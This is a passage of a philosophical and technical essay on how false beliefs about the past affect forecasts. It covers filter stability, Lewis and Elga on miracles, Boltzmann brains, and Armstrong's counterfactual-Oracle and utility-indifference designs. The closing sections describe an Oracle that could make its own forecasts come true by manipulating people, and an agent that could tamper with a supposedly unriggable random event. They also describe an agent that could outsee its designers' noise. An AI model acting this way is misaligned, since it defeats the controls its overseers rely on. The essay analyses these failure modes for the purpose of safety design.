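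Decoupling still holds with the dial. The waiting times are the same at every position, so Ana and Ben make identical forecasts of when the lamp will go on and off. They disagree about where the pointer is now as well as about where it was, but neither disagreement affects anything they will observe as long as the cover stays on.

### When observations reveal the state

Van Handel (2007), in *Observability and nonlinear filtering*, asks when agents who see the same observations must end up agreeing about the hidden state. He calls a model observable if two different sets of starting probabilities always lead to different probabilities for the observations. The dial is not observable, because starting at 1 and starting at 3 produce the same lamp signals.

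Van Handel first shows that forecasts converge, using the same kind of martingale argument as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. He then shows that in an observable model, any continuous function of the present state can be approximated by the expected value of something computed from later observations. Two agents with the same forecasts must therefore have the same beliefs about the state. The result requires neither mixing nor noise, but the agent's prior must not rule out anything about the initial state that could be true.

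In this argument, the agents first come to agree about future observations, and observability then implies that they also agree about the state. The agreement about the state is useful to an engineer who has to repair the machine or plans to install a second sensor, but not to someone who only wants to forecast the existing sensor's readings.

Observability can also bring different estimates together when the process itself magnifies early differences. *Uniform observability of hidden Markov models and filter stability for unstable signals* (2008) covers cases where the hidden quantity grows without limit, including linear models with normally distributed noise. For illustration, suppose a quantity grows by 10 per cent a step, and two agents' estimates of its starting value differ by one metre. Without measurements, their estimates are 117 metres apart after fifty steps. If each agent starts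 with an uncertainty of one metre and measures the quantity every step with an error of about one metre, the difference after fifty steps is about a millimetre and a half. An agent who was certain of the growth rule and of a starting value that was wrong by one metre would ignore the measurements and be 117 metres out after fifty steps.

Van Handel's 2007 paper shows that, for finite models with noisy observations, the filter is stable if and only if the process itself erases every difference that the observations cannot reveal, provided the agent's prior does not exclude the truth. The dial with a noisy lamp meets this condition because the pointer's random movement erases the difference between starting at 1 and starting at 3.

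If the prior may be zero anywhere, the process must instead have exactly one ergodic class, meaning one set of states that it can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. This condition does not involve the observations, which van Handel calls somewhat surprising. With one class, an agent that puts all its weight on a wrong state gives every state in the class some probability a moment later, and its beliefs then converge as usual. With two classes, an agent that puts all its weight on one never gives the other any probability, because the process can't move between them.

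Baxendale and colleagues also show that, for a process with several classes, the filter is stable if the classes can be told apart from the observations and the prior does not rule out the true class. The classes need not differ in their average readings. Suppose the locked room contains either a slow machine that switches with probability 0.1 or a fast one that switches with probability 0.4. Both are on high half the time, but with the 90 per cent sensor, consecutive readings match 76 per cent of the time for the slow machine and 56 per cent for the fast one. If Ben gives both machines positive probability, his filter will recover from a wrong belief about the starting setting. If he gives zero probability to the slow machine and the room contains one, no merging event can correct his error, because neither machine ever turns into the other.

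### Deciding before the past has faded

Convergence doesn't help an agent with a decision it must make at the start. In *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) ask how much an agent loses by following a plan that is optimal under an incorrect prior, and whether this loss goes to zero as the prior approaches the true one.

Suppose the total cost lies between 0 and C, and let d be the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the true one. Replacing one prior with the other changes the expected cost of any fixed plan by at most C × d. This bound applies to both the agent's plan and the best available plan, so the agent's extra cost is at most 2 × C × d.

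This limit holds even with a zero prior, but its value depends on what the agent excluded. If the machine had one chance in a hundred of starting on high and Ben gave that chance zero, he loses at most 2 per cent of C. If the machine was certain to start on high, d is 1 and the limit is not useful.

Mixing reduces the loss, but by less if early results count most. Suppose Ben's loss each minute is proportional to the gap between his belief and Ana's, and each minute counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. With the machine that switches with probability 0.1, his total loss is 3.6 times the first minute's loss, compared with 10 times if the gap never shrank.

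The results on filter stability above all assume that both agents are right about how the system works and how the observations reach them. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) studies mistakes about these rules. Suppose Ben thinks that a high machine switches to low with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. With no sensor, his probability for "high" settles at one third, while Ana's settles at one half. The gap remains because Ben's mistake about the rules affects his forecast again every minute, whereas a mistake about the start would affect it once and then fade.

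### Which past facts have lasting effects

The slow and fast machines are a simple example of an ergodic decomposition, which separates a process into its possible long-run patterns. *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999) develops a version for agents who learn from observation.

*Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, their 1997 working paper, explains the idea with a coin. Somebody picks a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, then tosses it forever. One can describe this process as a single distribution over sequences, as a mixture of coins with different biases, or as a mixture of complete sequences, each fixed in advance. The single distribution is too coarse, because someone who knew only that would keep improving their forecasts by looking at the tosses. No number of past tosses would reveal the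 rest of a fixed sequence, so that description is too fine. The mixture of biases avoids both problems, because an observer eventually forecasts as well as someone who knows the bias, and that person learns nothing more from the tosses.

Jackson and colleagues prove that such a description exists for every asymptotically mixing process. Roughly, a process is asymptotically mixing if, once an agent has seen enough, what happens next has little bearing on the distant future. The description is unique apart from differences that don't affect the distant future.

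An agent can deny a past fact without lasting harm to its forecasts if the fact has no bearing on which pattern the process follows. Suppose the first toss used one of two coins, with a chance of heads of 2/3 or 1/3, and every later toss uses a fair coin. Ben can permanently rule out the coin that was actually used first, and after the first toss his forecasts will still be as good as anyone's. If the tosser had kept using the first coin, the same denial would spoil every later forecast, as it did with the altered pack of cards, because the chance of heads on later tosses would depend on which coin it was.

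The decomposition concerns the distant future, so it doesn't show how long a denial will affect predictions before it becomes harmless. The machine that switches once in a trillion minutes has only one long-run pattern, but without a sensor, Ben's mistake about its starting setting would make his forecasts of later settings inaccurate for longer than anyone could wait.

### Is a complex and random world enough?

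*JFK was not assassinated* claims that the denier will reach a merging event "as long as the world is complex and stochastic enough". The theorems support this for a world that has finitely many states, can get from any state to any other, and gives the agent noisy observations. In such a world, an agent that knows the rules will eventually hold the right beliefs about the present, whatever it denies about the start. But a world can be complex and random without meeting those conditions.

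The randomness has to be in the agent's model. Ben's machine never switched, but he recovered from his mistake about it because he thought it might switch. If the machine did sometimes switch, and Ben was certain that it couldn't, the real randomness would not help him.

A process can also be highly random and still never forget part of its past, if the randomness doesn't affect that part. A world could contain billions of fluctuating parts and one fact that never changes, such as which cards the dealer removed from the pack. Adding more parts that fluctuate without affecting the pack would make the world more complex and more random, but an agent that was wrong about the pack would be just as wrong.

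Jackson and colleagues construct a thoroughly random process that an observer cannot learn. It uses infinitely many coins, each with its own unknown bias, and keeps introducing new ones. However long an observer has watched, a substantial share of future tosses will use coins the observer has never seen. Suppose a mint made all the coins on one day long ago. Two agents who disagree about what the mint did will come to agree about each coin as they watch it tossed, but they will disagree again about each new coin. Asymptotic mixing rules this process out because it allows early events, but not arbitrarily late ones, to have lasting effects.

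Complex worlds contain many records that, like the drawer, surface late. Suppose an engineer wrote down the machine's first setting and sealed the note in an archive for fifty years. With a switching chance of 0.1, the machine's current setting gives almost no information about its first one after an hour, but the note still records it. The complete state now includes what the note says, which never changes, so the process has two ergodic classes instead of one. The sensor in the locked room gives no information about the note. For fifty years Ana and Ben make nearly identical forecasts of every reading, yet on the day the archive opens, Ana is certain that the note says "high" and Ben is certain that it says "low".

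As with the coin under the cup, Ben can recover only if he had already allowed for a mistake or a forgery. If he gave the engineer one chance in a thousand of writing the wrong word, the note adds 6.9 nats to his log loss.

More records make forgetting slower. Suppose that each copy of a document has a 1 per cent chance of perishing each year, independently of the others. A single copy has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. With ten copies, the chance that at least one lasts is 99 per cent. The chance that any copy survives falls to 1 per cent after about 460 years with one copy, and after about 1,830 years with a million. Copying therefore delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it, unless people make new copies as fast as the old ones perish. The time it takes for a fact to be forgotten depends on its most durable record, however quickly everything else changes.

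Under the denier's final miracle, the president dies at the same instant as in the standard account, so a file that an official wrote and sealed a week later has the same contents in both histories. But a film that caught the bullet in flight would show a hit in one history and a miss in the other, and the bullet's resting place would also differ. Complexity makes it more likely that the denier can think up some miracle, but it also increases the number of records that the miracle has to cover. Armstrong's condition is sufficient only if complexity adds routes to a common future faster than it adds records, and a process being complex and stochastic doesn't guarantee this.

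Checking the records one at a time is also not enough to establish that a fact has left no trace. On the dial with four positions, neither the lamp's log nor the pointer's present position alone contains evidence about whether the pointer started at 1 or 3, but the two together show which it was.

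## Physical arguments about how different pasts reach the same present

In a hidden Markov model, two histories can merge because the hidden state changes at random. Physics may not allow this. Under deterministic laws such as Newton's, each complete state of the world has exactly one lawful past and one lawful future, so two histories that differ at any time differ at every time, unless a law is violated. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, considered how large a violation they would need to merge.

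### A small miracle to part, a large one to rejoin

Lewis wanted to explain why the future seems to depend on what people do now, while the past does not. In his theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A happens. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this seems to give the wrong result for "if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war." That sentence is presumably true, but a world in which he presses the button and a small fault prevents the war looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does.

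Lewis replied by describing these worlds in detail. Suppose the button works perfectly and Nixon never presses it. One alternative history matches ours until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He then presses the button, and the war follows. Lewis calls the extra firing a miracle, meaning only that it breaks the laws of the world where Nixon doesn't press the button. This tiny miracle is a divergence miracle because it separates two histories that had been identical.

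In another history, a second tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire and prevents the war, but the two histories still have not merged because pressing the button left other traces. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the click is on tape, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger has left through the window. His memoirs may also be more sanctimonious, which may lead a few readers to make different decisions.

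A convergence miracle would have to remove all these traces to make the histories exactly alike again. Rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape, cooling a wire and altering a memory are different kinds of change, so the miracle would consist of many small miracles in many places. Lewis concludes that convergence takes a large, scattered and varied miracle, while a small one is enough for divergence.

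Lewis's measure of similarity gives first priority to avoiding large miracles and second priority to matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. By that measure, the world with the war is the closest one in which Nixon presses the button, because it contains only one small miracle and matches ours until just before he presses. The measure treats past and future alike. The asymmetry between them arises because an event usually has few separate sufficient causes but leaves many separate sets of traces, each of which would be enough, given the laws, to establish that it happened. Lewis calls this an asymmetry of overdetermination. He does not think it holds in every world, since a world containing a single atom would lack it.

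Armstrong's miracle in Dallas is a convergence miracle, and the later it happens, the more it has to alter. Five minutes after a gunshot, light from the scene has travelled 90 million kilometres, so a miracle that late would have to alter things across that whole distance. A miracle at the instant of death would have to alter only a few traces, such as the bullet's path.

The more traces the miracle has to alter, the lower its prior should be. Suppose it must alter ten separate traces, and the denier gives each violation an independent chance of one in a million. The prior is then 10^-60 instead of the one in a trillion used earlier. With the other figures unchanged, the miracle would become more probable than the thorough conspiracy after about 13,000 items instead of 2,062.

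### An egg that nobody cracked

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), Elga argues that convergence can require as small a change as divergence. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. The argument depends on the difference between a macrostate, which describes measurable properties such as temperature and pressure, and a microstate, which gives the exact position and velocity of every particle.

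If every particle's velocity in the 8:05 microstate were reversed, the whole process would run backwards under Newton's laws. The egg would return its heat to the pan and become raw, while vibrations in the pan and the air would converge on it, throw it up into its shell and seal the shell around it.

Only a tiny share of the microstates in which a cooked egg sits in a pan at that temperature have the coordination needed to behave this way. They are scattered among the others in specks and thin strands, so almost any slight change to one gives a microstate that behaves normally. Elga therefore imagines shifting a few molecules in the pan. They strike their neighbours at the wrong angles, the disturbance spreads through the pan and into the air, and the converging waves never form. The egg stays in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

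Reversing all the velocities again gives a microstate that differs from the real one at 8:05 only in the positions of a few molecules, yet nobody cracked an egg in its past. Instead, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, grew fresher, warmed up, and by 8:05 was a fried egg. Gretta's memory of cracking the egg and her neighbour's video of her doing so are both false, though nobody forged them.

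If a small miracle at 8:05 moves those few molecules to where they really were, everything afterwards matches the real world exactly. Lewis had assumed that a world where the event never happened would lack traces of it until a miracle produced them, but in Elga's world the traces exist before the miracle.

A forecaster doesn't need even the small miracle. Without it, the molecules stay slightly out of place and the egg keeps cooling normally. These tiny differences may eventually grow into large ones, such as different weather, but someone who can't see the molecules has no reason to expect one kind of weather over another. Two people could therefore disagree about whether anyone cracked the egg, make the same forecasts, and both believe that nothing ever broke the laws of physics.

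Elga calls it an empirical claim that a small, local change is always enough. He does not prove it, but makes it plausible by describing how rare and scattered the coordinated microstates are. The claim also requires the parts of the system to affect one another strongly, so that the disturbance spreads. He thinks this is true of many everyday processes, including milk mixing into coffee, glass shattering and water boiling.

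### What survives of Lewis's view

In the past that Elga's example describes, the disturbed region is larger the further back one looks, and throughout it rotten eggs become fresh and cold pans heat up on their own. Such a past violates the second law of thermodynamics, according to which entropy (roughly, disorder) almost never falls in a closed system. If both histories must obey the second law, removing the traces of an event is as hard as Lewis thought.

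Lewis ended his paper regretting that he could not connect his asymmetries with the asymmetry of entropy. Elga's egg example shows a connection, because traces are reliable evidence only if entropy was lower in the past. A line of footprints shows that somebody crossed a beach only if the sand was smooth beforehand. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* quotes the physicist von Weizsäcker's general version of this point, that improbable states count as documents of the past only if even less probable states came before them.

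Philosophers have repaired Lewis's theory in different ways. Jeffrey Dunn, in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences*, adds a rule that worlds must also respect the laws of the special sciences, and he treats the second law as one of these. Elga's world then no longer counts as close to ours. According to *Taming Entanglement* (2025), many writers trace the asymmetry to a low-entropy beginning of the universe, which limits how the past could have differed. Under either repair, if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg, her breakfast would have been different but her shopping the day before would have been the same.

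### Right about the future, wrong about the past

Ludwig Boltzmann explained the second law of thermodynamics by counting the microstates that fit each macrostate. A macrostate's entropy is proportional to the logarithm of that number, or more exactly of the volume those microstates occupy in the space of all possible states. High-entropy macrostates contain vastly more microstates, so a system that starts in a low-entropy one will almost certainly move towards higher entropy. In the 1870s his colleague Josef Loschmidt objected that the underlying laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning implies that entropy was also higher in the past. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) gives the example of someone who remembers that their ice cream was more frozen a while ago. By Boltzmann's reasoning, the ice cream is very unlikely to have been more frozen, and the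 memory is probably false.

The problem is easy to work through in a toy model with 100 numbered balls split between two boxes. At each move, someone draws a number at random and transfers that ball to the other box. If the left box now holds 80 balls, the next ball comes from the left with probability 0.8, so the number there tends to fall towards 50. On average, each move removes 2 per cent of the excess over 50.

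The moves would follow the same rule if played backwards. An agent who knows only the present count, and thinks each ball was equally likely to be in either box long ago, will therefore make the same estimate for thirteen moves ago as for thirteen moves ahead. The right-hand column of the table shows what changes if the agent also learns that the left box held all 100 balls 26 moves ago.

| Time | Expected on the left, from the present count alone | Expected on the left, with the starting count added |
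|---|---|---|
| 26 moves ago | 68 | 100 |
| 13 moves ago | 73 | 89 |
| Now | 80 | 80 |
| 13 moves ahead | 73 | 73 |
| 50 moves ahead | 61 | 61 |

The starting count corrects the past and leaves the forecasts exactly as they were, because the present count is the state.

For the universe, the missing information is the Past Hypothesis, which Albert named in *Time and Chance* (2000). *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) defines it as the claim that the universe was initially in a low-entropy macrostate, and notes that Boltzmann suggested the idea in 1896. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) explains that conditioning on the Past Hypothesis means discarding every history in which it is false. In the histories that remain, the ice cream was more frozen in the past and Gretta did crack her egg.

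With real matter, the match between forecasts is less certain than with the balls, because a macrostate leaves out the details of the particles. Among the microstates that fit the present macrostate, the Past Hypothesis keeps only the rare ones with a low-entropy past. The forecasts stay the same only if these behave like the others from now on. The egg suggests that they do, since its real microstate at 8:05 is one of the rare ones and it still cools normally, but this example doesn't prove the same for matter in general. *Can Conditioning on the “Past Hypothesis” Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?* disputes Albert's claim that the Past Hypothesis, together with equal probabilities for the remaining microstates, explains all the one-way behaviour that thermodynamics describes.

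A low-entropy beginning does not by itself guarantee a normal recent past either. If the left box held all 100 balls 200 moves ago, the numbers have had time to even out. The 80 balls there now are then probably the result of a recent fluctuation, and the expected count for fifty moves ago is only about 63. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) makes the same point about the universe. It models the universe's entropy as a random process that follows the same rule in both directions of time, then conditions on the entropy both at the Big Bang and now. For some values, entropy would have been higher in the very recent past than it is today, so the second law would have failed in that period, even though every future test would still confirm it.

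They also consider a universe whose entropy was at its minimum in the year 1000 and rose in both directions of time. Records of the last thousand years would be reliable, including those of all the experiments of modern physics, but ancient Rome would probably never have existed. This resembles Russell's five-minute hypothesis with an earlier date. Someone who believed in the year-1000 minimum would make the same predictions as someone who believed in the Big Bang, as long as they agreed about the entire present macrostate.

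### Parts of the present that nobody has seen

That last condition is hard to meet, because nobody knows more than a small part of the present macrostate. With only partial knowledge, the Past Hypothesis affects forecasts too. Boltzmann once suggested that the universe might be in equilibrium, with our region an enormous random fluctuation. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so on this view the universe should contain no more order than its observers need to exist. In the toy model, if the moves go on forever, a count of 80 on the left will turn up about 5 × 10^20 times as often as a count of 100.

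*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) quotes Richard Feynman's prediction that, if the order we see were a fluctuation, any part of the world we looked at for the first time would be "mixed up". Astronomers have looked much further since Boltzmann's day and have kept finding order.

*A Mechanism for Entanglement?* gives an everyday example in which scraps of paper fall from a window and somebody picks up two with matching torn edges. Someone who assumes they came from one page expects the writing to continue across the tear, while someone who treats every arrangement of the unseen scrap as equally probable expects nonsense. Assumptions about the past likewise affect predictions about an unexcavated fossil or the engineer's sealed note. The Past Hypothesis therefore leaves an agent's forecasts unchanged only if its information about the present already covers whatever it will later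 observe.

### An agent that discards its own evidence

The extreme case of a small fluctuation is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of particles in equilibrium, with false memories. Carroll estimates that they appear at a rate of about e^(-10^66), which is so small that the choice of units makes no difference. But if the universe lasted long enough and kept fluctuating, they would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. In his example of a very long-lived universe, there are at most 10^124 ordinary observers and about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains. The standard model of cosmology may describe a universe of this kind, though Carroll thinks quantum theory could prevent the fluctuations.

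A person who believed they were a Boltzmann brain would expect their experience to stop or dissolve into chaos almost at once, because nothing around the brain would keep it alive. In a dialogue by Carroll, a scientist tries to use this as a test. She checks the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second, and finds it still there. Her opponent replies that in a universe dominated by fluctuations, almost everybody who remembers passing that test is also a recent fluctuation. The test therefore works only for someone who trusts a memory at least one second old.

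A serious objection to any agent that rejects the entire ordinary past is that it must explain where it got the physics it uses for its forecasts. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, point out that laws relate what happens at different times, so nobody can infer them from the present alone. Physicists rely on records of past experiments. If those records are reliable, their readers are not Boltzmann brains, and if they are unreliable, there is no reason to believe the laws that led to the idea of Boltzmann brains. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument for Boltzmann brains to a murder case in which the prosecution shows a video that incriminates one man and hides a second video that shows a robber committing the crime.

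In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains*, Rovelli and Wolpert, now writing with Scharnhorst, come to a more cautious conclusion. Let A be the claim that the records are reliable and B the claim that we are Boltzmann brains. The standard argument for B makes P(B | A) close to 1, since reliable records support the laws and the laws seem to imply B. But P(A | B) is close to 0, because a Boltzmann brain's records are accidental. Probability theory also requires that

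P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

If P(A) is close to 1, the right side is close to 1 and the left side is close to 0, which is impossible. At least one of the three assumptions must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which, so it doesn't refute B.

Wolpert and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of what to condition on. The argument for Boltzmann brains uses only the universe's present entropy, and the Past Hypothesis uses only its initial entropy. They argue that a consistent Bayesian should use both, along with any other entropy values known with confidence. Conditioning on suitable values rules out Boltzmann brains. But nobody can justify trusting the evidence about the Big Bang without some prior assumption that records are reliable, and Wolpert and colleagues take no side on which assumption is right. This seems a fair assessment of the logic, though it gives no positive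 reason to distrust records.

The denier is in much less trouble, because it rejects only one event. How much evidence it loses depends on what it believes instead. If it believes in the miracle, it accepts a single exception to the laws and can still trust every laboratory's records. If it insisted on unbroken laws, it could adopt a past like the one in Elga's example, with a few molecules in slightly different places this morning. The disturbance would then spread backwards in time for decades before reaching 1963, and traces within the disturbed region would be false. The denier would probably have to give up most of modern physics along with the assassination, which is more than it would lose by accepting one miracle.

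### Ruling out the scenario in advance

Carroll accepts that no evidence can refute the idea that we are random fluctuations, since the evidence might be part of the fluctuation. He calls theories in which most observers are such fluctuations "cognitively unstable", because nobody can believe one and also believe they have good reasons for it. He recommends giving these theories of the universe, as wholes, a prior of zero or very close to it, because he argues that science would be impossible otherwise.

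Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, raises a difficulty about cases in which people can create deceived observers, for example as computer simulations. Suppose a government builds a machine that will create huge numbers of them if anybody starts a nuclear war, and otherwise none. Giving such observers zero probability was supposed to protect science, but here it absurdly implies that nuclear war has zero probability too, unless something mysteriously stops every attempt to build the machine. One could instead assign zero to every hypothesis on which such observers might be created, but that would exclude many futures in which nobody creates any. Elga says his objection is far from decisive, but it does show that a zero prior about observers can affect forecasts of ordinary events once somebody connects the two, as the omniscient questioner did with the denier's belief about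 Oswald.

In another reply, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci argues that the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain would rest entirely on ordinary science, so it can't undermine ordinary science. Elga tests this argument with an imaginary pill, Labelscramble, that makes people see random text on pill bottles. Somebody swallows a pill, looks at the bottle and seems to read "Labelscramble". If they believe the label, they should stop trusting their reading of labels, which seems to remove their reason for believing it.

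Bayes' rule resolves the puzzle. Suppose they initially thought there was a one in a hundred chance that they had taken Labelscramble, and that the chance of seeing random text is 0.9 with the drug and 0.001 without it. On Elga's assumptions, seeing random text multiplies the odds that they took it by at least 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, to at least about nine to one. They can reach this conclusion without trusting their eyes, as long as they know that the experience was much more likely with the drug than without it.

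Evidence can therefore make people doubt the faculty that supplied it, without contradiction. If other explanations are also possible, such as a mislabelled bottle, the person should conclude only that something odd is going on. Elga thinks the same may be true of the cosmological evidence. It would be unreasonable to become confident that we are Boltzmann brains, but Dogramaci's argument does not show that we may go on trusting science as before.

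Elga himself suggests a method he calls bracketing, which he illustrates with a story from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Two roads lead to Shangri-La, and everyone who arrives by the first acquires a false memory of having taken the second. A traveller tosses a coin to choose her road and takes the second. Until she enters the city, she is certain which road she took. Once inside, she would have the same memory whichever road she had taken, so her probability of having taken the second should fall to one half. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't produce this change because it can't lower a probability of 1. In bracketing, she sets aside her trust in her memory of the road, keeps everything else she knows, and then treats the fact that she has the memory as evidence.

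An agent that could set aside its certainty about Kennedy might come to accept the assassination, which the denier never can. It would need a reason to distrust that belief and enough other beliefs to judge it by. But somebody who suspects they are a Boltzmann brain has to set aside almost all their memories and all of science at once. Elga says he has no idea what they should believe after that, and he tentatively concludes that arguments from instability do not solve the problem.

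## A design argument for an event that separates the future from the past

The denier's false belief about the past had almost no effect on its forecasts. For an Oracle that only answers questions, Armstrong instead wanted a supposition that changes its predictions about the future but not its beliefs about the past. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy can raise its score by choosing an answer that comes true because people act on it. A comment on *problems with counterfactual oracles* repeats Armstrong's example, in which a forecast that a company's shares will fall to zero scares away investors and customers and bankrupts the company. An Oracle that acted as if nobody would read its answer would gain nothing from such a forecast.

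The supposition should disturb as little else as possible. Let B be any event before the moment when somebody would read the message, and A any event after it. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong's condition amounts to this:

P(B | message unread) ≈ P(B)

P(A | message unread) may differ from P(A)

The first line rules out an Oracle that reasons from "nobody will read this" to "there must have been a fire in the building". The second line allows that a world without the answer may go differently. Armstrong writes the condition for a message that somebody reads, but this is almost certain to happen, so assuming it hardly changes anything. The condition is more demanding when applied to an unread message.

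### A noisy wire

In 2015 Armstrong described a way to get this behaviour without giving the agent a false belief. A signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas. It nearly always gets through, but very rarely the molecules happen to move together in a way that replaces the signal with a random one. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle. It is very improbable but, unlike Lewis's miracles, breaks no law of physics.

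The designers then alter the agent's utility, the number that measures how much it values an outcome. If the noise leaves the signal alone, utility is a constant C, whatever the agent does. If the noise overwrites the signal, the agent keeps its original utility function. Let N be the overwriting, and let V(a) be the average utility of action a when N occurs:

Expected utility of a = P(not N) × C + P(N) × V(a)

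To choose between actions a and b, the agent subtracts one expected utility from the other, and the terms with C cancel:

Difference = P(N) × (V(a) − V(b))

As long as P(N) is positive, its value doesn't affect which action is best for the agent. The agent chooses as if it were certain of the overwriting, even if the chance of it is one in a trillion.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a general version and illustrates it with a coin. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. It would risk a million pounds to win a penny, because losing the million on heads would not change its reward.

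The cancellation also requires that the agent cannot influence N. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If the agent can rig N, the formula becomes

Expected utility of a = C + P(N | a) × (V(a) − C)

and both the probability and the constant matter again. Suppose C is 0 and the agent can expect a utility of 10 if the noise strikes. By heating the gas, it might raise the chance of overwriting from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, which would double its expected utility, so it would have a reason to work on the gas. With C at 20 it would try to protect the signal instead. Armstrong simply assumes that the agent can't make the miracle more likely, and he concedes that this may take a careful definition of what counts as one.

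### The code that arrives anyway

In Armstrong's main example, the wire leads to a second AI, which switches on only if it receives one particular code of 100 binary digits. If it receives anything else, it erases itself. The operators send the code.

The first agent knows that the code will almost certainly get through. But its actions affect its utility only if the noise overwrites the signal, in which case the wire delivers 100 random digits. The chance that these match the code is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. The agent therefore plans as if the second AI will not switch on.

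Then the code arrives intact, as the agent expected. If the chance of overwriting was one in a trillion, the probability that noise overwrote the code and reproduced it by luck is now about 8 × 10^-43. The cancellation still works because this probability is positive. The agent now acts as if the noise had replaced the code with an identical code, which is what Armstrong means by a false thermodynamic miracle. This is a merging event like the denier's, because the second AI ends up in the same state whether the wire carried the original code or noise happened to rewrite it. From here on, the agent's plans therefore suit the real world.

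Armstrong argues that the agent doesn't prepare for this reversal, even though it can foresee it, because its utility is constant in nearly all the worlds where it will have to reverse. Suppose that preparing for the second AI loses the agent 1 unit of utility if the code doesn't arrive and gains it G units if the code does arrive. An ordinary agent would prepare for quite a small G, but this agent prepares only if G is more than about 10^30, because it weights the gain by 2^-100.

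Armstrong warns that the agent plans for a world in which the overwriting happened, including how people would respond. If an instrument beside the wire records the state of the gas, the engineers in that world will see an astonishing reading and may stop the project to investigate. The agent would then prepare for an investigation that will not happen.

### Why the Oracle needs more than the denier

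*An oracle standard trick* applies the same construction to Oracles. Armstrong recommends that designers run an Oracle's output through a random process of this kind by default. The Oracle then acts as if the noise will destroy its message before anyone reads it.

By Bayes' rule, this fully meets the condition on earlier events only if N is equally likely under every possible past. If N is almost equally likely under every realistic past, the condition is approximately met. For example, if no realistic past makes N more than 1 per cent likelier than another does, supposing N changes the odds between any two realistic pasts by at most 1 per cent.

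The denier needed only one route from its false past to the public record. The Oracle's condition is harder to meet because it has to hold across all realistic pasts, and a single exception can make it fail. But engineers can build the Oracle's random event, unlike the denier's, which nobody built.

Designers can easily produce the exception by choosing the wrong event. Suppose they tell the Oracle to act as if its message goes unread, for whatever reason. The Oracle assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the staff having already abandoned the building. If they have, the message has a 50% chance of going unread. Otherwise the chance is one in a million. Given that nobody reads the message, the probability that the staff have left rises from 0.001 to 0.998, and the Oracle answers questions about a world in which some disaster has emptied the building. *Conditioning Predictive Models*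 (2023), which considers how to use AI systems that only predict, raises the same worry. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so a model conditioned on being ignored may infer that something strange is going on.

A dedicated random device avoids this if it fires often enough. If the device erases one message in a trillion, and there's a one-in-a-billion chance that a saboteur has rigged it to erase everything, an erasure is a thousand times more likely to be sabotage than noise. Unless the definition of the event excludes sabotage, the Oracle will act as if a saboteur is at work. If the device erases one message in a hundred, sabotage accounts for only one erasure in ten million. The size of P(N) cancels when the agent compares actions, but it still affects what the agent supposes about the past.

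Once somebody has read its message, the Oracle is in the denier's position, acting on something the evidence contradicts. Armstrong's solution is to reset it. An agent that has to keep running can't rely on a reset, and may have to go through something like the denier's long adjustment.

### Seeing through the noise

Armstrong suggests noisy wires, quantum events and chaotic processes as sources of randomness. He says it doesn't matter whether the process is truly random or the agent merely can't predict it. Relying on the agent's inability to predict the process depends on the limits of its abilities, which designers could misjudge.

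Suppose an Oracle has measured the gas so precisely that it can calculate that the noise won't strike. The overwriting can then happen only if some of the Oracle's beliefs about the past are wrong, perhaps because its instruments failed or somebody fed it false readings. Supposing that the overwriting will happen therefore makes the Oracle act as if one of these things happened. If the false readings came from somebody who also controls its other sources, it will distrust those as well. Armstrong describes this failure as the Oracle seeing through chaos in ways its designers thought it couldn't.

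He also considered a version that needs no gas. The sender first runs the agent to find the probability it gives each of the 2^100 possible codes, then sends the code with the lowest probability, or the first in numerical order if there is a tie. The agent won't receive any code it considers likelier than the rest, so to be consistent it must give them all the same probability. The tie means the operators know the code will be a hundred zeros, while the agent can't give that code a probability above 2^-100. Armstrong trusted the physical version more, because an agent might evade the computational restriction or spread its probabilities slightly unevenly.

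### Objections to the wire

A commenter on the 2015 proposal worried that the agent's behaviour could become erratic after it collected compelling evidence that the noise did not strike. The remaining hypotheses in which the noise did strike might be bizarre, such as a demon deceiving the agent. Armstrong agreed that this was a concern but thought it was solvable once the principles were right, and he doubted that anyone would use an actual wire in a gas cloud.

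The 100-digit code makes the problem worse than his reply suggests. When the code arrives, the agent has to suppose that random digits happened to match it, which has a probability of 8 × 10^-31. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-trillion probability to a fault that makes any signal look like the code, the fault is about 10^18 times more probable than the coincidence. The agent will then act as if its senses have failed and the second AI is off. With a ten-digit code, the coincidence has a probability of about one in a thousand, which makes it much more probable than the fault. But the agent would also assign that probability to the code's arrival beforehand, so it would ignore the second AI less completely.

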